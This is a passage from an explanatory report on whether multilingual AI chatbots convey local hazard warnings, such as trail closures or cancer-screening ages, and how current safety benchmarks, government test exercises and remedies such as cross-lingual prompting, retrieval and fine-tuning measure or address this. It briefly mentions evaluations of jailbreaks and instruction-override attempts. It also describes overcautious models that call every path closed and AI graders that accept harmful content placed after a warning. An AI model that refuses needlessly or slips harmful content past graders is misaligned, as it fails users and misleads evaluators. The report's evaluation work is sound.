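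Dey and colleagues describe seven examples but do not say how many of the 244 answers HealthBench marked unfairly. Two of the paper's authors judged the answers, and some of the others work for the charity. The paper is good evidence that a widely used test can penalise correct local advice, but it does not show how often this happens. Myna Bolo also works in Hindi and Marathi, but the study covered only English answers, so it shows a mismatch between countries rather than languages.

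### What do professionals think?

Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 medical professionals, 121 people who work on language technology and 57 anthropologists. Each chose between two statements. The first was that the language of a question should not influence the answer, which should depend only on current science. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, so the answer should follow medical practice in the culture the language belongs to.

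In Germany, 65% of the medical professionals chose consistency, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Of these results, only Germany's differed from an even split by more than chance would explain. Among people in language technology, an average of 61% across the three countries favoured consistency, but no country's result clearly differed from an even split. By contrast, at least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation.

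The survey shows that experts disagree, but neither of its two statements included a sensible third option, which is to base the answer on where the person asking lives. The second statement tied the answer to the culture of the language, which is a poor guide for a language spoken in 20 countries. Eight respondents similarly commented that language and culture are not the same thing. The most common theme, in 13 of the 44 relevant comments, was that the medical content should stay the same while its wording adapts to the reader.

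The sample also came from only three countries, all rich, and some of the medical respondents had not yet graduated. The survey did not include patients as a group. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether consistent or adapted answers lead to better outcomes for the people who ask.

They also had 11 open language models answer the survey in the role of each profession, to check whether models could stand in for the respondents. When playing medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for real medical professionals. A developer who asked a model what doctors want would therefore get a misleading answer.

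### A migrant asks about cancer screening

Suppose a 46-year-old woman who has moved from Japan to Germany asks a chatbot, in Japanese, when she should start screening for bowel cancer. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* (Nakajima, Saito and Nishikawa, 2026) collects recommendations from the G7 countries, and the table gives some of them.

| Country | Age range | Recommended tests |
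| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 40 to 74 | Stool test every one or two years |
| United States | 45 to 75 | Several options, from a yearly stool test to a colonoscopy every ten years |
| Germany | Over 50 | Colonoscopy every ten years, or other tests more often |
| France | 50 to 74 | Stool test every two years |
| Italy | 50 to 69 | Stool test every two years, with another test once between 55 and 64 |

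If consistency is the goal, the chatbot should give her the same answer in Japanese, German and English, but consistency doesn't determine which answer that should be. If the developers use the American guideline as their reference, the chatbot will tell her in all three languages that she should have started at 45.

If the answer should follow the culture of the language, as in the survey's second statement, she gets the Japanese rule and is told she is six years late. A chatbot might answer this way by default. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that even general requests for advice get culturally different answers in different languages.

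Neither answer gives the German guideline's recommendation for someone her age. To provide it, the chatbot first needs to establish that she lives in Germany, by asking her or from other clues. It should then give the German rule in whichever language she uses. Much of the dispute disappears once the location is clear. People in the same place should get the same advice in every language, though advice can differ between places.

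Some of the answer should be the same everywhere. A stool test checks for hidden blood in both Germany and Japan, and a drug works by the same mechanism in every country. Blood in the stool is a reason to see a doctor at any age. The starting age for screening, the type of test, the cost and the place to book it should depend on her location, sometimes down to the province or municipality. Nakajima and colleagues note that one Canadian province starts screening at 45 instead of 50, and that some Japanese municipalities offer colonoscopies.

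Screening ages depend on both evidence and local resources. The American panel lowered its starting age from 50 to 45 after a study estimated that this would add 22 to 27 years of life per 1,000 people. In the United Kingdom, the recommended range was 51 to 65 with the colonoscopy capacity available at the time, and 50 to 74 if capacity was sufficient. The woman's risk did not change when she moved. A helpful answer would therefore give the German rule first and then mention that Japan and the United States start earlier, so that she can discuss it with a doctor.

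Her past may matter as well, since she may have had a screening test in Japan or have a family history that calls for earlier checks. For some diseases, an earlier country of residence matters more than the current one. Chagas disease, which is common in parts of Latin America, can damage the heart decades after infection. If a Brazilian living in Germany asks about heart trouble, a chatbot that considers only diseases common in Germany could miss it. When a question comes in Portuguese, the chatbot has reason to ask where the person has lived, but it shouldn't assume the answer.

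For the chatbot, translating the right advice into her language is probably easier than getting the advice right. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), four leading models translated 22 medical documents from English into eight languages and back. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity to the original was 0.948 for languages with a lot of digital text and 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole. The study did not include Japanese, and a similarity score can stay high even when a translation changes a dose or drops the word "not".

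Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates medical facts that should stay fixed from advice that may vary. Dey and colleagues suggest keeping tests such as HealthBench but adding dated, region-specific criteria. Graders would then check the screening age given to the woman in Germany against the current German guideline, whichever language she asks in.

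## Do current safety evaluations test for this?

Dey and colleagues propose local criteria with dates for medical questions, and these would also work for questions about a closed path or an avalanche bulletin. The main multilingual safety tests, which check whether a model refuses requests or whether a filter recognises harmful text, have no similar criteria.

### What the benchmarks measure

Lemofouet and colleagues' August 2026 review of safety research on low-resource languages covers 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 search results. Most of the benchmarks they list cover toxic language, hate speech or attempts to get around a model's refusals. A few come closer to local knowledge. ML-Bench takes its safety rules from regional regulations, and Uhura tests truthfulness in African languages. But they describe no benchmark that checks whether a model passes on a local warning. The nearest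 case is the Hausa test on rat poison and insecticide, and they write that benchmarks almost completely neglect risks of this kind.

The review may have missed relevant work because it covers only English-language papers found with search terms such as "safety", "jailbreak" and "toxicity". That search could easily miss a study of travel advice in a tourism journal, like the Basque one.

Protections against harmful content are generally weaker in low-resource languages, as the review concludes. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found this for four African languages.

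*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, one of the regional benchmarks. It has 1,341 short texts, each with a version in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. The researchers used it to test 13 guardrails, programs that screen what people write to a model or what the model writes back. Each guardrail had to flag a text as harmful or let it through.

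The score, called F1, combines the share of harmful texts that a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best guardrail averaged 82.3% across the four languages. Amazon's guardrail scored 66.5% in Singlish but 0.6% in both Chinese and Tamil. About 77% of the texts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 87%, higher than the best guardrail's average.

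*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested more directly whether filters can tell harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. It compared five open systems with native speakers in 11 languages, and the systems did worse in 51 of the 55 combinations. But even a perfect filter wouldn't help the hiker, because a filter can only block text, not add a missing closure.

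*AlbanianLLMSafety*, by Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), tests the model's answers instead. It contains 2,951 short prompts in 11 categories, including self-harm, violence and radicalization. An annotator wrote the prompts in Albanian rather than translating them from English, which should make them more like what Albanians type. An answer counts as safe if the model refuses or redirects the user appropriately, and as unsafe if it produces harmful content.

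The 354 health prompts come closest to hazard advice, since they include questions about dangerous diets and self-medication. Even in these prompts, the danger is in the request itself. Someone who asks for a good place to swim, without knowing that the local health office has closed the beach, hasn't made a dangerous request that the model could refuse.

### Why a perfect score can miss a warning

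Suppose a hiker asks for a pleasant half-day walk, and the park closed the obvious path on Tuesday. Here is how three possible answers would do in the usual kinds of test:

| Answer | Avoids helping with harm? | Avoids a needless refusal? | Does the warning arrive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model declines to discuss mountain routes | Yes | No | No |
| It describes the path and the views | Yes | Yes | No |
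| It says the park closed the path on Tuesday and suggests another | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third answers get the same marks. But the second could send the hiker under falling rocks because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

A grader can't detect this fault without the park's notice and the date of the question, however well they know the language. A model could therefore get a perfect score on refusals in every language and still omit every local warning. A poor score may be slightly more informative, because a model that does badly on refusals in Lithuanian may well do badly on local warnings too.

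### What Anthropic and government institutes test

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. For its September *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, Anthropic gave the model harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without extra instructions, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Both figures combine all seven languages, so they could hide a weak result in one of them.

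For the harmless requests, the score counts only refusals, so an answer that left out a vital warning would pass. For the harmful requests, protective information could even count against the model. Many of the answers that failed discouraged drug use but included practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic marks these answers strictly to see more of the ways a model can fail. A hazard test would need the opposite approach, because answers would fail mainly by giving too little detail.

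The card also reports that the model scored 94.0% on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English and includes questions about local culture. The model scored 66.7% on HealthBench, whose criteria can penalise an answer for leaving something out. However, the card's table of contents lists no test of local hazard warnings.

An Anthropic system card from early 2026 has a section called "Multilingual factual honesty". Judging by its name, the section covers whether the model's statements are true. Such a test would catch a missing warning only if the model was asked for it. Anthropic's cards also don't show what OpenAI or Google test.

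Government institutes have run a larger multilingual exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human markers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

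*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the exercise as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. None of the five categories in the exercise covers missing safety information.

The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts then no longer worked as tests of misuse. One was about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. The team advised the institutes to take the region into account in future tests. Tests of hazard advice would also need to do this.

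The institutes' next joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with a separate part on cybersecurity. Singapore also ran a challenge in which people from nine countries tried to provoke culturally biased answers. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) praises the challenge for covering more than English. Neither exercise was about hazard advice.

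Local institutions may also have little say in a joint test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers in the first exercise but did not choose the models or define the measures. That arrangement would hardly work for a test of local warnings, because it takes local people to know which warnings matter.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. It adds that English-only tests can miss knowledge recorded mainly in other languages. The forum is concerned that a model might pass on dangerous technical knowledge, but the same gap in testing affects protective knowledge.

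### How to test for missing warnings

A suitable test could begin with 200 warnings that local authorities have published in the local language. Half would cover standing hazards, such as a gully where rocks fall every spring, and half would be recent notices, such as trail closures and bathing bans. For each warning, the testers would save a dated copy, note when the authority changed or lifted it, and record whether the information exists in English.

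The test also needs a control set of 100 hazards that people know about everywhere. For instance, someone might ask which stove to take for cooking inside a tent in the rain, and a good answer would warn about carbon monoxide. Like the hiker's question, this one doesn't mention danger. The two sets should match in how serious the hazards are and how readily the questions prompt a warning. Otherwise, a lower score on local hazards might only mean that those questions were harder.

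Native speakers would write each question in the source language, in English and in a third language, which for a Polish warning could be Lithuanian. Each local question would also have two versions, one that names the path and the mountain range and one that only implies the place. The second version might say that the hiker is staying in Zakopane, a town at the foot of the Polish Tatras, and wants the quickest way to the five lakes.

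The testers would ask the model every question with and without web search. That gives 12 versions of each local question (3 languages × 2 forms × 2 search settings) and 6 of each control question, or 3,000 in all. Asking each version five times to see how much the answers vary would produce 15,000 answers per model.

Evaluations need to treat recent notices separately when search is off, because many will be newer than the model's training data, which for Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026. In those cases, the best a model can do is say that it may not have the latest notices and tell the hiker where to check.

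Testers would sort the failures into three types:

- **Omission.** The answer recommends the affected route without the warning. A general reminder to check conditions isn't enough.
- **Wrong place.** The answer applies a rule or warning from somewhere else, such as a Slovak closure on a Polish path.
- **Outdated advice.** The answer relies on information that has since changed, such as an old guide that calls a closed path open.

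If the model suggests a different path that is open and safe, the answer shouldn't count as a failure, because the hiker doesn't need the warning. Testers should also ask about the closed path after it reopens, to catch models that call every path closed. Such a model would never omit a closure, but hikers would soon stop believing it.

Marking 15,000 answers by hand would be slow, so testers would probably want another language model to do most of it. They should check its marks, because in the joint exercise the AI marker disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Across the languages, the most common source of disagreement was answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, which the AI marker often accepted. An AI marker might also accept an answer that says "check the weather before you go" but leaves out a closure. The Frontier Model Forum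 recommends checking AI markers separately in each language.

Even experts might not mention every hazard, so a hazard test could put its questions to mountain guides and health officials and compare chatbots with them. Sabadin and colleagues did something similar when they compared filters with native speakers rather than with a perfect score. If the guides mention only 85% of the hazards, it would be unfair to expect 100% from a chatbot.

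A published test usually becomes less useful as its questions and answers end up in training data. The Frontier Model Forum suggests replacing questions regularly, which would be fairly easy here because authorities publish new closures all the time.

### Working out what went wrong

The table shows invented results for the standing hazards and the control, with the place named. Each figure is the share of answers that gave the right warning.

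| Hazards | Web search | Asked in Polish | Asked in English | Asked in Lithuanian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known everywhere | Off | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| Local to Poland | Off | 60% | 48% | 42% |
| Known everywhere | On | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| Local to Poland | On | 90% | 66% | 54% |

With search off, the model gave 90% of the well-known warnings in Polish but only 60% of the local ones. Both figures are for answers in Polish, the local language, so the 30-point difference is used to estimate the effect of missing knowledge. This estimate may be too high, because a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it in Polish.

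When the question about a local hazard was in Lithuanian, the share fell from 60% to 42%. This 18-point loss is the language effect. For well-known hazards, the same change of language lowered the share by only four points, which measures the model's general weakness in Lithuanian. The other 14 points of the local loss are specific to local warnings. Testers should also compare the losses on the ability scale from *The Masked Advantage*, where the local loss is still about twice the general one.

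The 48-point difference between 90% and 42% consists of a 30-point knowledge effect and an 18-point language effect. If the testers had asked only in Lithuanian, they would have seen the low score but not learned that missing knowledge was the larger cause.

With search, the model gives 90% of the local warnings in Polish, only two points below its rate for well-known warnings. In Lithuanian, search raises the share of local warnings from 42% to 54%. But the language effect doubles to 36 points, because search helps people who ask in Polish much more. A developer who looked only at the Lithuanian scores would see an improvement and might not notice the growing gap.

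A real test would need more hazards to measure small differences. With 100 in each set, chance could easily shift the 14-point estimate by ten points in either direction. Sabadin and colleagues also show that when many languages are tested, the measured gap between the best and worst tends to be too large, even if the system serves them all equally well. For example, if a model's true score were 80% in each of 11 languages and testers used a separate set of 100 questions for each, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 13 points.

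Sorting the failures by type would help explain the remaining errors. With search on, 46% of the Lithuanian answers about local hazards failed. Suppose 30 of those 46 points were omissions, 12 were outdated advice and four were warnings for the wrong place. The testers could repeat the failed questions and give the model the Polish notice directly. If the warning now appeared, the search had probably missed the notice or returned it with other pages that outweighed it. If the warning was still missing, the model had failed to use the notice it was given.

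## Which remedies work, and how well?

Giving a model the notice, as in that last check, is the most effective remedy measured so far, but somebody has to find the notice first. A hiker can instead reword the question in seconds. Retraining a model takes a developer, and only the park authority can publish a closure. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on hazard warnings, so the measured effects come from tests on other kinds of facts.

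### Hints in the question

Goldman and colleagues used ECLeKTic to test how much hints help. They first gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only the question, then added more information at each step, ending with the original Wikipedia text.

| What the model got besides the question | Right in the source language | Transfer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 55% | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from other languages | 55% | 64.4% |
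| The name of the source language | 59% | 70.0% |
| The source language and the article's original title | 63% | 75.8% |
| The source text | 98% | 96.0% |

The middle column is the published overall success divided by the transfer score. The general hint made no significant difference, but naming the language added almost eight points. The hiker would write "use what you know from Polish sources", which takes almost no effort.

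The title added another six points, but a hiker would probably gain less by copying a Polish name from a map. This is because the title for the question about Brad Pitt's German voice is the answer itself, "Tobias Meister", whereas a hiker can't tell from the name "Świnicka Ławka" that the ledge is dangerous. Still, the original spelling is easier to match than a mistranslation such as "Svinicos perėja".

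### Working through another language

A prompt can also tell the model to translate the question, answer it in the other language and translate the answer back. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* compares several versions of this on ECLeKTic, without web search. Its figures are plain accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the transfer scores above.

| What the prompt told the model to do | Right answers |
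| --- | --- |
| Answer the question | 38.4% |
| Reason in the query language first | 44.6% |
| Work through English | 47.6% |
| Work through the source language, named in the prompt | 51.0% |
| Decide where the fact comes from, then work through that language | 53.1% |
| Do the same 13 times and pick an answer | 59.3% |

In one example, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had earned his law degree. It named the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess, when it worked through English. When it chose Spanish instead, it correctly named the National University of La Plata.

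The single-attempt method that scored 53.1% suits an app designer because users don't have to know the source language. It also helped most where models were weakest. Accuracy rose from 29.7% to 48.7% for questions in Hindi, but only from 47.4% to 54.2% for those in German. The test did not include Lithuanian.

Making 13 attempts costs roughly 13 times as much and adds only six points. At least one attempt was right for 81.7% of the questions, partly by luck, but the selection method often picked a wrong one. An app that looks for warnings could instead show any danger that even one attempt mentions, then check it with a search. That would catch more real warnings but also raise more false alarms.

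Current chatbots may already get some of this benefit, because many now use built-in reasoning by default, and the researchers turned it off in Gemini 2.5 Flash. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of Korean facts, found that reasoning helped much more in a model's weaker language than in its stronger one.

Telling a model which language to think in has a smaller effect. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, machine-translated multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English. They told four models to think in the original language and answer in English. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and test language, but by only 0.1 to 3.2 points.

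Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for instance, got 67.6% of the Korean questions right when they were asked in English, and adding the instruction raised that to 69.3%. It got 78.1% right when they were asked in Korean, so the instruction closed about a sixth of the gap. The gain may be small because, unlike the prompts in the other study, the instruction doesn't make the model write out the question in Korean.

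However, asking in the local language did not always improve scores. On the Arabic questions, Mistral Small scored 61.6% when asked in Arabic and 66.5% when asked in English, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.4% and 75.5%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini scored five or six points higher in Arabic. A model with poor Arabic can lose more from misreading the question than it gains from better recall.

Leading chatbots handle Polish well, so asking in Polish is sensible for the Tatras. The hiker doesn't need to know Polish, because the chatbot can translate both the question and the answer. For a valley whose language has very little digital text, trying both the local language and English would be safer.

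Developers can also train a model to do this without a prompt. *x1* (2026) describes a model that learned to think in the language of the culture a question is about. It recalled fewer facts per answer than the model it started from, but recalled them 5.7 to 7.9% more accurately. Fewer but more accurate facts are better for exam questions, but perhaps not for questions about hazards, because a warning is often an extra fact that the user didn't ask for.

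### Translating the pages or the search

Even with these prompts, a model needs a search to find information about last week's rockfall. Park and Lee proposed DKM-RAG, which is applied after the search. It translates the retrieved pages into the query language, has a language model rewrite each one using its own knowledge, and gives both the translations and the rewritten versions to the model that answers.

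DKM-RAG raised four small models' scores on Korean questions from 27–41% to about 55%. Most of the gain came from translation, which on its own raised scores to 49% or 50%. Jang and colleagues also found that models answer better when given a passage in the query language instead of an English passage with the same meaning.

DKM-RAG did less well in a retest with larger models. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared it with methods that change the search query but not the pages. The paper's own method, DELTA, combines the original question with an English translation, the subject's names in both languages and a hint about the region. If the question seems tied to a particular culture, DELTA repeats the local-language parts to give them more weight.

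The table shows results for Qwen3 235B, averaged over the languages in each group. The score is again based on matching three-letter sequences.

| Method | Spanish and German | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No translation | 63.8% | 42.6% | 1.4 |
| Translate and rewrite the pages (DKM-RAG) | 61.6% | 40.0% | 3.8 |
| Translate the question into English | 61.3% | 57.8% | 1.2 |
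| Combine both languages in one query (DELTA) | 62.9% | 62.7% | 1.1 |

With one model, DKM-RAG took almost three times as long as using no translation and scored slightly lower. It raised the average score of the other two models tested, by 2.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3.1. A model that reads foreign pages well has less to gain from translations but is still exposed to their errors.

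The rewriting step is also risky for warnings. A model that supplements a closure notice from its training data may add old trip reports, or cut the closure as a minor detail. An app that translates pages should keep the original text and date next to the translation.

The table shows much larger gains from changing the query, but most of them are in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which penalises names in the wrong script. In Spanish and German, Qwen did slightly worse with DELTA than with no translation, while the other two models gained one to five points. Lithuanian uses the Latin alphabet, so a similar method might help the hiker only a little.

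English queries also had an advantage because most of the answers were in English. The English Wikipedia contained the answer page for 73% of the questions, while the Japanese, German and Korean editions each had it for less than 2%. English queries wouldn't have this advantage for a path closure in the Polish Tatras, where the equivalent is a search in Polish.

A chatbot could search in Lithuanian, Polish and English, then combine the results. That would triple the number of searches, though they could run at the same time. Park and colleagues used the English Wikipedia and the edition in the user's language, so they didn't test questions answered only in a third language. The case for searching in Polish is strong, but it is based on where the notice is rather than on a measured result.

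### Showing the user a conflict

Searching in three languages makes conflicting results more likely. When results conflict, the hiker should see both versions, with their dates, but models rarely show both unless asked. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when models read texts of about 1,000 words containing two conflicting answers, they almost always gave one without mentioning the other.

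The researchers had prompted the models to reply with only a name, which discouraged any explanation. When they removed that instruction in some of the tests, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority.

An app designer therefore can't rely on the answering model to detect a warning. One option is to run a separate check on each page, whatever its language, using the question "Does this page report a closure or danger on this route, and on what date?" The app could then show any such page above the answer. This requires an extra model call per page, and its effect is unknown.

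### Retraining the model

When two pages disagreed in the WALDO test, models mostly followed the one in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this preference in three small open models.

The first remedy is to switch off some of the model's attention heads, small components that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each step. The researchers looked for heads that favoured the source-language answer when the question was in the source language, and the English page's answer when the question was in English. They then switched off the eight with the strongest effect. This requires no training, but it may affect other things the model does.

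The second is light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the version with the best results, training reduces this quantity:

loss = S(altered answer, English question) − S(original answer, source-language question) − λ × S(original answer, English question)

S is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of an answer, so more likely answers have a higher S. The constant λ sets the weight of the last term. Reducing the loss makes the altered answer less likely and the original answer more likely in both languages.

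The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the original fact when asked in the source language than when asked in English.

| Model | No change | Eight random heads off | Eight selected heads off | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 61.2 | 56.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 1.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 58.6 | 55.7 | 0.9 |

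Switching off the selected heads reduced the gap by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.3 for random heads. Fine-tuning on only about a tenth of the data almost eliminated the gap.

However, the fine-tuning requires knowing which answer is right. In the training examples, the original fact was always in the non-English article, so a model could reduce the loss by learning to always follow that article. The gap also shrank when the researchers swapped the facts, but this doesn't rule out that the model learned to do so, because such a model would have no gap in either arrangement, even though it would always be wrong after the swap.

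A hazard version would have to teach the model to prefer a newer notice from the responsible authority, whatever its language. Developers could build examples from past closures, since the park recorded when each one began and ended. Some examples should have the current information in English and an outdated page in Polish, so that the model doesn't learn to choose by language. Nobody seems to have tried this.

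*Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead trains the model while it searches in several languages. The reward should reduce both the model's bias towards some languages and conflicts between languages, and the paper reports competitive results.

Further training can also improve what a model recalls without searching, but the gains so far are small. Kang and Kim continued training Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 statements about Korean culture. Training on the statements in Korean hardly changed its score on questions about Korea asked in English (from 62.8% to 62.9%). Training on English translations raised that score to 64.6%, but the score for the same questions in Korean fell from 65.5% to 64.3%. Putting "Let's think in Korean" before the original Korean statements worked almost as well in English (64.5%), without the loss in Korean.

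General training on translated text may not help either. According to *PolyFact* (2026), training on matching texts in two languages can improve a model's translation without improving its recall of facts across languages. The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* suggests that local facts benefit least from training in another language. In the MAPLE test, location labels in the training data added only two or three points. Retraining also takes too long to help with a closure that lasts a week.

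### What the publisher can do

The park authority can help every chatbot at once by making its notice easier to find and interpret. The Common Alerting Protocol, an international standard for emergency alerts, has separate fields for the type of danger, its urgency and severity, the area it affects and the time it expires. Software can use these fields to check whether a closure is still in force, instead of inferring it from a paragraph of Polish. One alert can also contain the same information in several languages.

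It is unclear whether today's chatbots read such alerts. Even if they do, authorities use the alert system mainly for storms and floods, so a short path closure may never enter it. A park could still put the path's name, its colour or number, the nearby summits, and the start and end dates on an ordinary web page. Writing the closure as a full sentence would also help, if the paper on the Nigerian statistics test is right that models learn little from tables in long reports.

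An English version is probably the most useful translation. It would directly reach people who ask in English, and search systems tend to favour English pages even for questions in other languages. Language would also no longer give old guides in English an advantage over it. A Lithuanian version would serve Lithuanians even better, but few parks can maintain notices in dozens of languages.

Larger agencies also struggle to reach people with limited English. In Michigan, making warnings accessible to them often takes extra effort, and immigrant-rights advocates say barriers remain, according to *Emergency agencies expand options for getting info to the public* (Daily Press, 2026). The US National Weather Service has turned to AI to translate warnings that it long issued almost only in English, according to a study discussed in *NOAA Bets on AI to Translate Weather Warnings* (Watts, 2026),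 a post on an opinion blog.

AI could also help write the alerts. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) sees a role for chatbots in disaster communication if people take their messages seriously. Since machine translation can distort how urgent a message is, someone who knows the language should check anything that might save a life. Authorities could reduce that work by translating standard phrases such as "path closed because of rockfall" once and reusing them, changing only the names and dates in each notice.

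### Warnings that never go online

In the invented example where each of the five steps works nine times in ten, making any one of them perfect raises the chance that the warning arrives from 59% to 66%. Better prompts can't make a model recall a notice that came out after its training, and a Polish search won't help if the model still relies on an old English guide. Even perfect weighing of sources won't help if the right page isn't among them. If nobody publishes the warning, the chance is zero however well the other four steps work.

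A park may be able to share a ranger's note from a trailhead board simply by posting a photo of it on its website with a line of text and a date. Knowledge that only a few older people in a valley hold is harder to collect. Somebody has to ask them which slope gives way after rain, get their permission to publish it and keep the information up to date. A mountain village may not have the time or money to do this for the chatbots that visitors use.

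Until then, a chatbot can tell the hiker that it found no current notice for the path, that the path may still be closed, and how to contact the park office or a nearby hut. The hiker may still have to phone someone who speaks only Polish, but a chatbot could at least translate the call.
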